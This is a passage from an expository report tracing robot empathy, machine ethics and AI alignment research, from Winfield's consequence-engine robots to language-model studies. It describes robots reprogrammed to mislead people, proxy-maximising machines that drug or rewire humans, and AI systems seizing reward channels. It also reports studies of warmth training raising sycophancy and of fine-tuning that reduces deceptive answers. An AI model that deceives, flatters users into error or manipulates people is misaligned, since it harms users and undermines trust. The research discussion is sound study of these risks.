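| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*_h | points to the wrong one | does nothing |

Suppose the buttons are a metre apart and the human is heading for the correct one. If the robot does nothing, she finishes a metre from the wrong button and *q*_h is about 1. If it points to the wrong button, she goes there and *q*_h is 0.08. The ethical robot chooses the action with the higher value, so it leaves her alone. For the aggressive robot the values are −1 and −0.08, so it sends her to the wrong button.

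These three robots correspond to different values of *w* in the opening section's formula, V(*a*) = T(*a*) + *w* × W(*a*). The ethical robot has a positive *w* and no task of its own, the competitive robot has *w* = 0, and the aggressive one has a negative *w*. Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising", but it leads them to seriously doubt that anyone should build explicit ethical decision-making into robots whose failures could kill, such as driverless cars.

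The researchers warn that a dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits users, that users or technicians could choose bad settings, and that hackers could change the rules of a whole fleet of cars at once. Encryption would help against hackers, and so would having the robot check its rules with a secure server and switch its ethics off if the check fails. The researchers doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. They argue that a car without explicit ethics would be much harder to turn into a weapon, because no short list of rules controls its behaviour.

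The argument is convincing only if the robot would have no model of people without its ethical layer. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, and a sales robot has to predict what will persuade a customer. An attacker who gains control of such a machine has most of what the aggressive Walter needed. Leaving out the ethical rules would remove an easy way to turn the robot against people, but it would also remove whatever protection the rules gave in normal use. The researchers don't estimate either effect, so the experiment shows how easily someone could reverse such a robot's aims, but not whether robots with ethical layers would do more harm overall.

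### Motivation without empathy

Robot A has motivation in the sense this report uses for empathic machines, because the predicted danger to H affects how A ranks all its actions, including those unrelated to comforting or helping anyone. The danger also outweighs A's own task, since A leaves its route to save H. The virtual human MAX never faced this conflict when he helped to build a tower.

Yet A has almost nothing that psychologists would call empathy. It has no emotion, so it can't share one. It doesn't recognise feelings, so a terrified H and a cheerful H on the same course would get the same score. It works out where H is going but not what H wants. The designers wrote the concern for H into the scores rather than having A learn it. Of the three processes that Paiva and colleagues require of an empathic agent, A has only a helpful response, because it has no mechanism for producing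 an empathic emotion and therefore nothing to modulate.

A's lack of an inner state is an advantage because A gets no relief from walking away, whereas an agent that shared H's distress might. Walking away also lowers A's score, because H would still fall in. This depends on A continuing to track H, which the cameras in the laboratory guaranteed.

Winfield doesn't think a robot has to be sentient to behave ethically. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he calls his machine an "ethical zombie", which behaves well because someone programmed it to. He told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that his robots, unlike adults, can't choose whether to behave ethically. When a blog reader objected that the dithering robot had no mind to change, he agreed that he had been too anthropomorphic. On Moor's scale the robot is at most a simple explicit ethical agent.

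However, A judges H's welfare only by whether H is in the hole. A wouldn't react if H were lost, out of power or about to drive off a table, unless a programmer had added those dangers. A person's welfare also includes things that have no position in space, such as privacy and dignity. RIBA, a nursing robot that Vanderelst and Winfield cite, comes a little closer to how a person feels, because it uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her.

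### Known worlds, few actions and hand-set values

The e-puck's designers had programmed a complete description of its surroundings, including the hole, into the simulator, and the robot couldn't respond if those surroundings changed. Ceiling cameras supplied everyone's position. Outside the laboratory, a robot would have to detect hazards and people with its own sensors, and its engine couldn't predict a fall into a hole that the sensors had missed.

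More detailed simulation is also slower. Winfield mentions a humanoid robot whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real speed on a workstation, so predicting ten seconds ahead would have taken forty seconds. A simpler simulation is faster but predicts less reliably. He leaves open how far ahead a robot should look and when it should start the simulation.

A grid of 30 points can cover a robot's possible movements in an arena of a few square metres, but not the actions of a robot that can also speak, lift things and open doors. The engine can only allow or block the actions it is given, so if none of them would rescue the person, it can't generate one that would. It also tests one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless step now will leave only bad options later.

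The designers chose the values by hand. The scores of 0, 4 and 10 are illustrations, and Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in their safety function arbitrarily, though they found that other numbers gave similar results. The assumptions about people matter more than these values. The stand-in for the human was always assumed to be unaware of the danger, so stopping her was always right. The robot would also stop a repair worker who meant to climb into the hole, and it has no way to ask her what she intends.

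The consequence engine has also had uses unrelated to ethics. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists work on safer robots and on robots that imitate another robot's goals instead of its exact movements. It also proposes that one robot could turn a simulated action into a spoken story, and a second robot with the same machinery could run that story in its own simulator.

### Verifying and recording the robot's choices

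Even 33 successful runs wouldn't show that a robot always follows its rule, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking, in which a program explores every possible course of events in a simplified version of a system. They rebuilt the scenario with two humans on a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

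The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. One human never fell into the hole, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot always moved first to a far corner, because that was the safe square closest to its goal. This put the hole between the robot and the second human. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell in.

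They then tested the engine without any particular world. They gave it four actions, each with any combination of four outcomes, in which the human or the robot fell into the hole or had a collision, for a total of 65,536 possible cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action predicted to put the human in the hole only when every action was predicted to do so. The proof doesn't cover the accuracy of the predictions, so it would still hold for a robot whose simulator was wrong about where people walk.

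A single score such as the one in the Nao experiments is hard to check in this way or for people to interpret afterwards. In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the measurements separate and compared options with explicit if-then rules. The rules first compare how close the human gets to danger. If two options are both good enough in this respect, or equally bad, the rules compare how well they carry out the robot's instructions, and then how safe they keep the robot.

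Bremner and colleagues also added a planner, which proposes new actions only if everything the controller suggests would leave the person in danger. This removes the need for a grid covering every possible move. But the planner suggests points where the robot could block the person's path, so its designers had to know in advance that blocking is the right kind of help. The researchers admit that this doesn't generalise well.

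An ethical black box, named after the flight recorders in aircraft, stores the robot's predictions, the rule it applied and the option it chose, with the time of each. After an accident, an investigator could find out whether the robot failed to predict the danger or predicted it and chose badly. The recorder would also help against the aggressive Walter, because an investigator could see the reversed rule in the log, although only after it had done harm.

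The group repeated the four Nao experiments with the new system and reported one representative trial of each. They also used model checking to prove that the decision rules follow Asimov's laws, but the proof does not show that the thresholds for "good enough" are sensible. For example, the robot counts a human as safe if she stays at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. The researchers chose that distance for their arena, and it would be far too short for a fire or a moving lorry.

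## Why AI alignment research grew up separately, 2000 to 2018

Winfield's robots used a person's distance from a hole as the measure of her welfare. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had suggested a different measure for machines far more intelligent than people. The machines would learn to recognize human happiness by sight and sound, and value it above everything else. His proposal applied the emotion recognition that Picard and others wanted for friendlier computers to what researchers now call alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend.

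Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought that carrying out the proposal would destroy the world, and the two men argued about it for years.

### Hibbard's machines that love people

In his column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), published in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard rejected rules such as Asimov's laws because they are always ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He argued that a machine that learns needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Emotions do this in people, so he wanted to give machines one basic emotion, unconditional love for all humans.

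Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability permanently into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness, as well as health and wealth, and use the predictions as values.

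Hibbard's machine is a pure case of motivation, because it has no task of its own. It relies on a trained recogniser to measure people's welfare. Hibbard thought it would be very dangerous to give such a machine any interests of its own, whereas Man, Damasio and others later argued that a machine needs a vulnerable body to care about anyone else.

Hibbard noticed that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, because that raises the average. He therefore suggested a mother as the model, since she values each of her children and attends to the one who needs her most.

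### The smiley-face objection

In May 2003, on a mailing list called SL4, Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's measure without making anyone's life better. It could give people "euphoride", an imaginary drug, or replace them with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to do either.

Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine wouldn't simply pursue the signal. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later attaches these simple values to a detailed understanding of her. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The comparison is limited because he presumably also cared about his wife in other ways, while the machine would start with only the signal.

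In 2006 Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a draft book chapter, asking whether the galaxy would end up covered in microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that a super-intelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and people don't mistake a smiley for a happy human. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine that could control a galaxy but couldn't recognise a face.

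According to Yudkowsky (2006), this confuses what a machine knows with what it values. There is no separate machine that reviews the program and rejects it if it does the wrong thing, because the program is the machine. A superintelligence might know that Hibbard wanted happy people and still rank its actions by whatever measure it had learned.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why that measure might be wrong. Suppose a learner is trained on photos of smiles, labelled positive, and photos of frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. Both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these labels. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of sorting them into positive and negative is a possible concept, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million images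 still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). The learner must choose among these by its own built-in preferences, which may differ from the trainer's.

Even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not be enough, Yudkowsky added, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This table uses invented numbers to show why testing might not reveal the problem:

| Action | Smiles the machine counts | Do people benefit? | Can a weak machine do it? |
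|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore everyone | 0 | no | yes |
| Help the people nearby | 10 | yes | yes |
| Force every human face to smile | 8 billion | no | no |
| Build microscopic smiling faces, if the recogniser accepts them | trillions | no | no |

A weak machine can choose only between the first two actions, and it makes the choice its designers hoped for. A more powerful machine can also choose the last two, but it scores the actions in the same way.

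Yudkowsky's argument shows that training examples can't guarantee that a learner acquires the right concept. It doesn't show that the learner would acquire a bizarre one, because that depends on which concepts the learner tends to favor, and Yudkowsky did not test any learner. Hibbard's reply has some merit on this point, but it doesn't answer the objection about forced smiles, which a system could produce without misunderstanding what a smile is.

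Hibbard had revised the design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning who counts as human and what counts as happiness, with people's agreement as the check. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could then mass-produce things that it classified as people agreeing. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard accepted that a machine built on his idea would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He cited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey on the general problem and called the smiley-face argument moot. Yet modifying people in this way is very close to what Yudkowsky had described in 2003 with the drug.

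Yoshida and Man's simulated agents, which responded to a partner's expression, had the same weakness on a small scale.

### Sympathy as an accident of evolution

Hibbard thought that machines needed something like love. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he didn't expect an AI to develop it. He used "empathy" to mean predicting another person by making one's own brain behave like theirs, and "sympathy" to mean also being hurt when they are hurt, which is roughly what psychologists call affective empathy.

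People have to use their own brains as models of other people's, he argued, because brains are similar but too complicated to understand from scratch. Evolution could then easily add a tendency to share others' feelings. An animal that winces when its relatives and allies wince will help them in all sorts of situations, without needing a definition of what they want.

A computer can run a separate model of another mind without needing to put itself into a similar state. Winfield's robot A later did this in a very simple way when it predicted where H was heading. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants only paperclips and isn't yet strong enough to ignore people. It would treat people like machines with levers, and might display a smile because that makes them easier to manipulate.

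Asada regarded mirror mechanisms as a robot's route to empathy, while Yudkowsky regarded them as a shortcut that a computer could do without. The two views are compatible, because Yudkowsky argued only that sympathy would not appear by itself in a machine that picks whichever action best serves its goals. His argument does not rule out building it in, as Yoshida and Man did in simulation. A designer who copied human sympathy faithfully would also copy its ability to switch off, which Yudkowsky noted lets people kill designated enemies without a qualm.

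### Learning what another agent values

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov tried to give a machine concern for others without giving it emotions. They began with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives a program of length *l* bits the weight 2^−*l*, so simpler explanations count more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

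An agent that valued only its rewards would have a reason to seize the channel that delivers them, or to force people to send high ones. Potapov and Rodionov therefore wanted the agent to value states of the world, and to use rewards only to learn which states are valuable. They compared this to parents teaching children new values by appealing to those the children already have.

The tests took place in small simulated worlds. The agent repeatedly passed through ten levels and collected random rewards between 0 and 1, which stood for bodily pleasures. One action carried a "social" penalty of −100, like a parent's disapproval. After a training period, all the bodily rewards changed. From then on, one agent still received the penalty, a second no longer received it but kept its learned values as an extra reward, and a third had neither. The table shows how often each agent took the action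 that had been penalized.

| World | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, agent keeps its learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has a fixed result | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Results are partly random | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Partly random, with a more regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The agent that kept its values behaved as well as the supervised one. But the danger stayed in the same place after training, so the test didn't include the unfamiliar cases that worried Yudkowsky.

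In another experiment, an agent had to learn a second agent's values without seeing that agent's rewards or actions. It first needed evidence that the second agent existed. Potapov and Rodionov compared how many bits it took to describe the first agent's history with and without a second agent in the model. The description with the second agent was longer at first but shorter after enough steps.

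To estimate the second agent's rewards, the first agent repeated the same action in a given state for a while and counted how often that state came up again. If the state came up more often after one action than another, the first agent took this as a sign that the second preferred that action. When the first agent added these estimates to its own rewards, the second did almost as well as when the first received the second's rewards directly. The first agent's own rewards fell, a tradeoff the researchers accepted.

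They call this agent empathic, though it doesn't share the other's feelings. It works out what the other wants and gives that weight in its choices, which amounts to cognitive empathy plus motivation. The count of returns can still be a poor measure of what the other wants, because an agent able to trap the other in one state would see it return there often, whatever it wanted.

Potapov and Rodionov did not settle how a machine should decide what counts as an agent, or how it should combine the values of several agents. They also asked whether a universally empathic machine might treat the universe as an agent and adopt its goals.

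### Machine ethics and very capable systems

Researchers in machine ethics had already proposed other ways to make machines behave well. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of Yudkowsky's institute argued that these would fail for a machine that was extremely good at achieving its goals. They imagined a "Golem Genie" that has unlimited power, takes its instructions literally, and will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe.

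A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat one blissful moment. Told to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules do no better. A machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle and could delete it or build another machine without it. A rule among its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs a definition of harm, which brings back the difficulty with pleasure. A machine that learns ethics from examples might learn the wrong principle, and would also create situations unlike any in its training. They retell a story, also used by Yudkowsky, in which an army's neural network seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny photos from cloudy ones. Yudkowsky said he had never traced its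 source, and the tanks appear on cloudy days in his version but on sunny days in theirs, so it is safer to treat the story as a parable.

They conclude that designers must state a safe machine's goals explicitly. They recommend basing those goals on what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have, but admit that nobody knows how to compute this.

Hibbard's complaint about a machine that is both brilliant and stupid also applies to the genie, as does Yudkowsky's answer. But the genie argument depends entirely on the machine having great power. Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine were meant for robots with few possible actions, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that a robot's model of people need only match its own complexity and field of use. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument gives no reason to think such a robot is unsafe, only a reason to doubt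 that its design would remain safe in a far more capable machine.

### Why robot empathy did not become safety research

Researchers rarely discussed why work on alignment and artificial empathy stayed separate. One exception is *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023), where Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio say that alignment researchers often neglected empathy "in favor of more deductive approaches". Texts from the period support this. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted explicit goals. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that only Hutter's proposal was rigorous enough that its author couldn't dodge criticism by promising a better algorithm, a standard that robots learning from caregivers would hardly have met.

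The two fields also had different aims. Paiva and colleagues write that empathic agents increase trust and engagement, lower stress, and seem friendlier and more caring. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter. Someone designing a chess companion for eight-year-olds had no reason to ask what it would do if it became far more powerful than people.

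Designers of social robots and virtual agents usually measured perceived empathy, which suited their aims but did not help with the institute's. A system could score well on an empathy questionnaire by smiling at the right moments, even if its goals were dangerous. This may have kept safety researchers away, but that is my inference, and I know of no one who gave it as a reason.

The most important explanation is probably that the empathic robots and agents had limited abilities, though this too is partly an inference. Yudkowsky argued that the danger appears only once a machine can get its signal without pleasing people. None of these robots and agents could do that to any serious degree, so experiments with them would have looked reassuring whether or not the design was sound. Safety researchers could therefore learn little from the results, and roboticists saw nothing alarming in them.

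Paiva and colleagues found that most models worked only in the setting they were made for, but this matters less as an explanation. It would have prevented anyone from reusing iCat's program in a general AI, but alignment researchers could have borrowed the idea without the program, as Hibbard did. At the time they mostly worked with arguments and idealised agents, which could not be applied directly in practice, as Potapov and Rodionov say of their own models.

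The evidence about funding is thin. Portuguese national funds helped pay for Paiva's survey, the US Army paid for Arkin's work, and Yudkowsky's own institute supported him. But Potapov and Rodionov worked on safety with Russian state grants, so the division between the fields wasn't simply one of public versus private funding.

The evidence about where people published is better. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he had singled him out because his editors wanted quotations from specific people, and most others with similar views had expressed them in conversation or on mailing lists. Yudkowsky had searched Hibbard's articles for a version he could cite from a journal. A roboticist who read only journals and conference papers would have missed much of the debate.

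Some philosophers doubted that empathy is a good moral guide. Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that morality doesn't depend on it, and Paul Bloom published his case against empathy in 2016. These doubts came too late to cause the split, since Yudkowsky had rejected Hibbard's proposal by 2003, for a different reason. They may have discouraged later attempts to bring the fields together, but none of the safety arguments described here relies on them. Muehlhauser and Helm do raise a related worry, that current human reactions are a poor thing to copy into a machine. They cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgements.

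### Contacts between the fields

The separation was incomplete, at least between alignment and machine ethics. Hibbard (2005) argued for regulating machines' motives in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, which he submitted to a symposium on machine ethics. The reference list of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) includes a paper by Nick Tarleton that presents, as an approach to machine ethics, Yudkowsky's own theory of what people would ideally want. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter cites Wallach and Allen as well as the Andersons, and it appeared in a book co-edited by James Moor, who devised the grades of ethical agent.

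Some robotics researchers did refer to concerns about AI risk. Vanderelst and Winfield mention the warnings of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about autonomous machines, and cite Picard's remark that the more freedom a machine has, the more it will need moral standards. Picard connected emotional computers with machine morality in 1997, four years before Hibbard's column.

The fields sometimes used the same ideas without referring to each other. The Sparrows used Nozick's experience machine against companion robots, and Muehlhauser and Helm used it to describe what a pleasure-maximising AI might do to everyone. Both pairs objected that a machine can produce a pleasant state of mind without the life people want. Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment with the reversed sign illustrates a basic claim of alignment research, that a machine's ability to predict people serves whatever values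 someone has given it.

Contact between alignment researchers and the builders of empathic agents is much harder to find. Potapov and Rodionov put empathy in their title, but none of their fourteen references concerns emotional computing or social robots. They cite Hibbard, Yudkowsky and Hutter, and their method of inferring values from behaviour does not use the emotion recognisers and appraisal models that others had spent two decades building. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) draws on both literatures, citing a computational model of affective empathy in a rescue task as well as work on human-compatible AI.

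## Language models replace the hand-built systems, from 2019

Most of the agents described so far detected an emotion, decided how to respond, and then chose from prepared words or facial expressions. In the late 2010s, researchers began to train programs that produced empathic replies by predicting text, which largely eliminated these separate steps.

### Learning replies from conversations

The best-known early resource was EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset that Rashkin, Smith and colleagues presented in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), which was published at a conference in 2019. The researchers, from Facebook and the University of Washington, paid 810 American crowd workers to chat in pairs. One worker picked one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "afraid", and described a time when they had felt that way. The other saw neither the word nor the description,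 and responded to the story as the first worker told it. This produced 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.31 messages each.

The models learned the listener's part. For a conversation *x* and the listener's real reply *y*, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log p(*y* | *x*),

where p(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that reply. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Nobody tells the model that a promotion is desirable, as an OCC program would require. It only learns that people tend to answer such news with congratulations.

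Rashkin and colleagues started with models trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. One answered a parent whose son had failed his exams with "Hopefully his mistakes can help you know what not to do on the tests." After further training on the new dataset, a model replied, "Oh no! Did he not study?" The table shows how crowd workers rated the replies for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the reply | Reddit only | With EmpatheticDialogues |
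|---|---|---|
| Model that writes its own replies | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Model that picks from stored replies | 2.82 | 3.76 |
| Larger model that picks from stored replies | 3.06 | 3.71 |
| Human listener | – | 4.19 |

Replacing the Reddit collection of replies with the new one raised the rating of the smaller model that picked replies to 3.45 without further training, so much of the improvement came from having kinder sentences to choose from.

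The researchers also tried putting a predicted emotion word in front of each message, similar to the detection step in older agents. This raised the larger model's rating to 3.93, but using a topic label instead, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, raised it to 4.03. Neither label helped the model that wrote its own replies. Emotion detection therefore had no clear advantage over a label largely unrelated to feelings. Some researchers still used emotion detection for a while. The model in *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) learned from emotion labels during training but did not receive them during testing.

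### What designers gained and lost

The main gain was open conversation. Laura's users had to click phrases in a menu, and Ochs's e-mail agent had no rule for why a message from home might be bad news. A large language model lets users describe such a message in their own words and can respond sensibly.

Lim and Yalçin point out that these models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the older systems. A reader can trace the pity of Elliott's taxi driver Harry to a few filled-in fields, and can calculate how far EMMA adopts MAX's anger. In a language model, no designer has set a number to represent liking. Researchers also can no longer tell output selection from motivation by inspecting the design, so they have to test the model's behaviour.

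Another loss was timing. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, a talking character from the European SEMAINE project, processed a person's video and speech in real time and reacted with its face and voice. Users preferred it to a version with an expressionless face and voice. A robot that uses a language model commonly turns speech into text, waits for a reply and reads it aloud, while other software supplies the gestures. Lim and Yalçin report that processing delays, limited hardware and the difficulty of combining the parts still hinder well-timed behaviour, especially in robots. Many newer systems avoid the problem by using only text.

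Some older products closed, including Woebot, a chatbot that the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017. It taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy using lines that its staff had written in advance. In an early two-week trial with 70 students, symptoms of depression fell more among those who used Woebot than among those who read an e-book. The company shut the app down in 2025. Darcy attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US drug regulator's requirements, so the closure isn't clear evidence that users had left for language models. Scripts still have an advantage in medicine because a clinician can check every line before a patient reads it.

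### How people rate a machine's empathy

Readers often rate language models' replies highly. In 2025 Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht reported that people who read replies to someone else's troubles found a model's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who or what had written each one. The people who had written about their troubles might have judged the replies differently.

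In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the empathic replies, and the researchers varied whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI. Participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them, according to the Hebrew University (2025), where the work originated. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Participants also felt less positive if they suspected that a person had used AI to write or edit the message.

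The two results are compatible. A model may write better sympathetic messages than most people, and readers may still value those messages somewhat less when they know that nobody spent time on them. Rubin and colleagues' finding also supports part of the Sparrows' case against companion robots, because it suggests that people want someone to care about them and not only to hear caring words, but it doesn't show that a model's reply is worthless to them.

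Laws that require a chatbot to identify itself as one may make its sympathy less effective, so a company that wants users to feel cared for has a reason to keep the notice inconspicuous.

Ratings of empathy also depend on who gives them. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that people used the rating scale very differently but tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathic. Such comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than average scores.

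### Warmth and accuracy

Laura's empathetic setting changed only her delivery, while the script determined what she said. A language model produces tone and content together, so training that changes one can change the other.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this on five models, from a small open one to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, making the tone warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples). They asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

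*Nature* published the final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in 2026. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
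| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points. These are well above the averages here and seem to describe the worse cases. The rows with a wrong belief measure sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are mistaken. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

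Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit from text also learns the other. They tested several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length barely changed the result. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, these models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more so.

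Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the damage comes mainly from fine-tuning on conversations unlike the test questions. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, either with the replies unchanged or with warm rewriting. Averaging their published scores over the three models gives this result:

| Test | Original models | After training on unchanged replies | After training on warm replies |
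|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy just as much, so warmth made no difference here. But this doesn't refute the earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on their larger models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small models and trained them on nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more accuracy from any fine-tuning, which could hide an effect of tone.

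Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, lowered its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. When the training examples were closer to the test questions, training on uniformly warm replies lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure. Models trained to be warm only where it suited the subject did better on that test in every case. The researchers' sycophancy test could hardly have detected a deterioration, because the original models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time.

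Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on how developers create the warmth. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had seen no such change in refusals. Their remedy was to include rude or difficult users in the training conversations and pair them with warm, calming replies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models that were instructed to play characters, and in nine of them the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. However, models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one.

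I think the evidence shows only that making a model uniformly warm can make it less accurate, so developers who do this should test its accuracy with sad and mistaken users as well as with plain questions. OpenAI met this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot too eager to agree. Most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which may respond differently.

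### Training a model to treat others like itself

At least one group, at the company AE Studio, has tried to use an idea from empathy research to make language models more honest. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that a person's brain responds in partly similar ways to their own pain and to someone else's. This overlap is greater in people who perform extreme acts of altruism and smaller in people with psychopathic traits.

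The researchers gave a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. Fine-tuning then reduced the difference between the model's internal activity in the two cases:

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²,

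where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the *n* numbers that one layer of the model computes for the sentence about itself and the sentence about Bob.

In the test, the model and Bob both want the more expensive of two objects, but only the model knows which room holds it. Bob asks the model where it is. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheaper object. They also scored each model's general ability out of 10 on a standard test.

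| Model | Deceptive answers before | With an instruction to be honest | After fine-tuning | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.3, 7.3 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.8, 8.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 9.0, 8.5 |

The two larger models also almost entirely stopped deceiving in new stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room. Mistral still deceived in nearly every treasure hunt and in 59% of the escape rooms.

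The effects are large, but the training sentences are very close to the test. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would choose the right room for itself, so training it to process Bob's request in the same way leads almost directly to the honest answer. The model might instead have learned only to name the room with the expensive object. A story in which Bob wants the cheap object would help distinguish these two explanations.

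Like self-projection in Rodrigues's characters, the method works only as far as the two parties want the same thing. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still tell their own knowledge from Bob's. The two smaller models always could, and the largest could 95% of the time. But the check covered only Bob's beliefs, not what he wants, and nothing in the training makes his welfare matter to the model. They acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and want to test the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

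None of the work's 37 references comes from social robotics or virtual agents, but one is a review of empathy in mammals by Frans de Waal and Stephanie Preston, whose perception-action model was also the basis of the virtual agent M-Path. The reference closest to the older systems is Empathic Deep Q-Learning, from 2019, in which a learning agent imagines itself in another agent's position. Carauleanu and colleagues consider it hard to scale because its designers coded the mechanism by hand.
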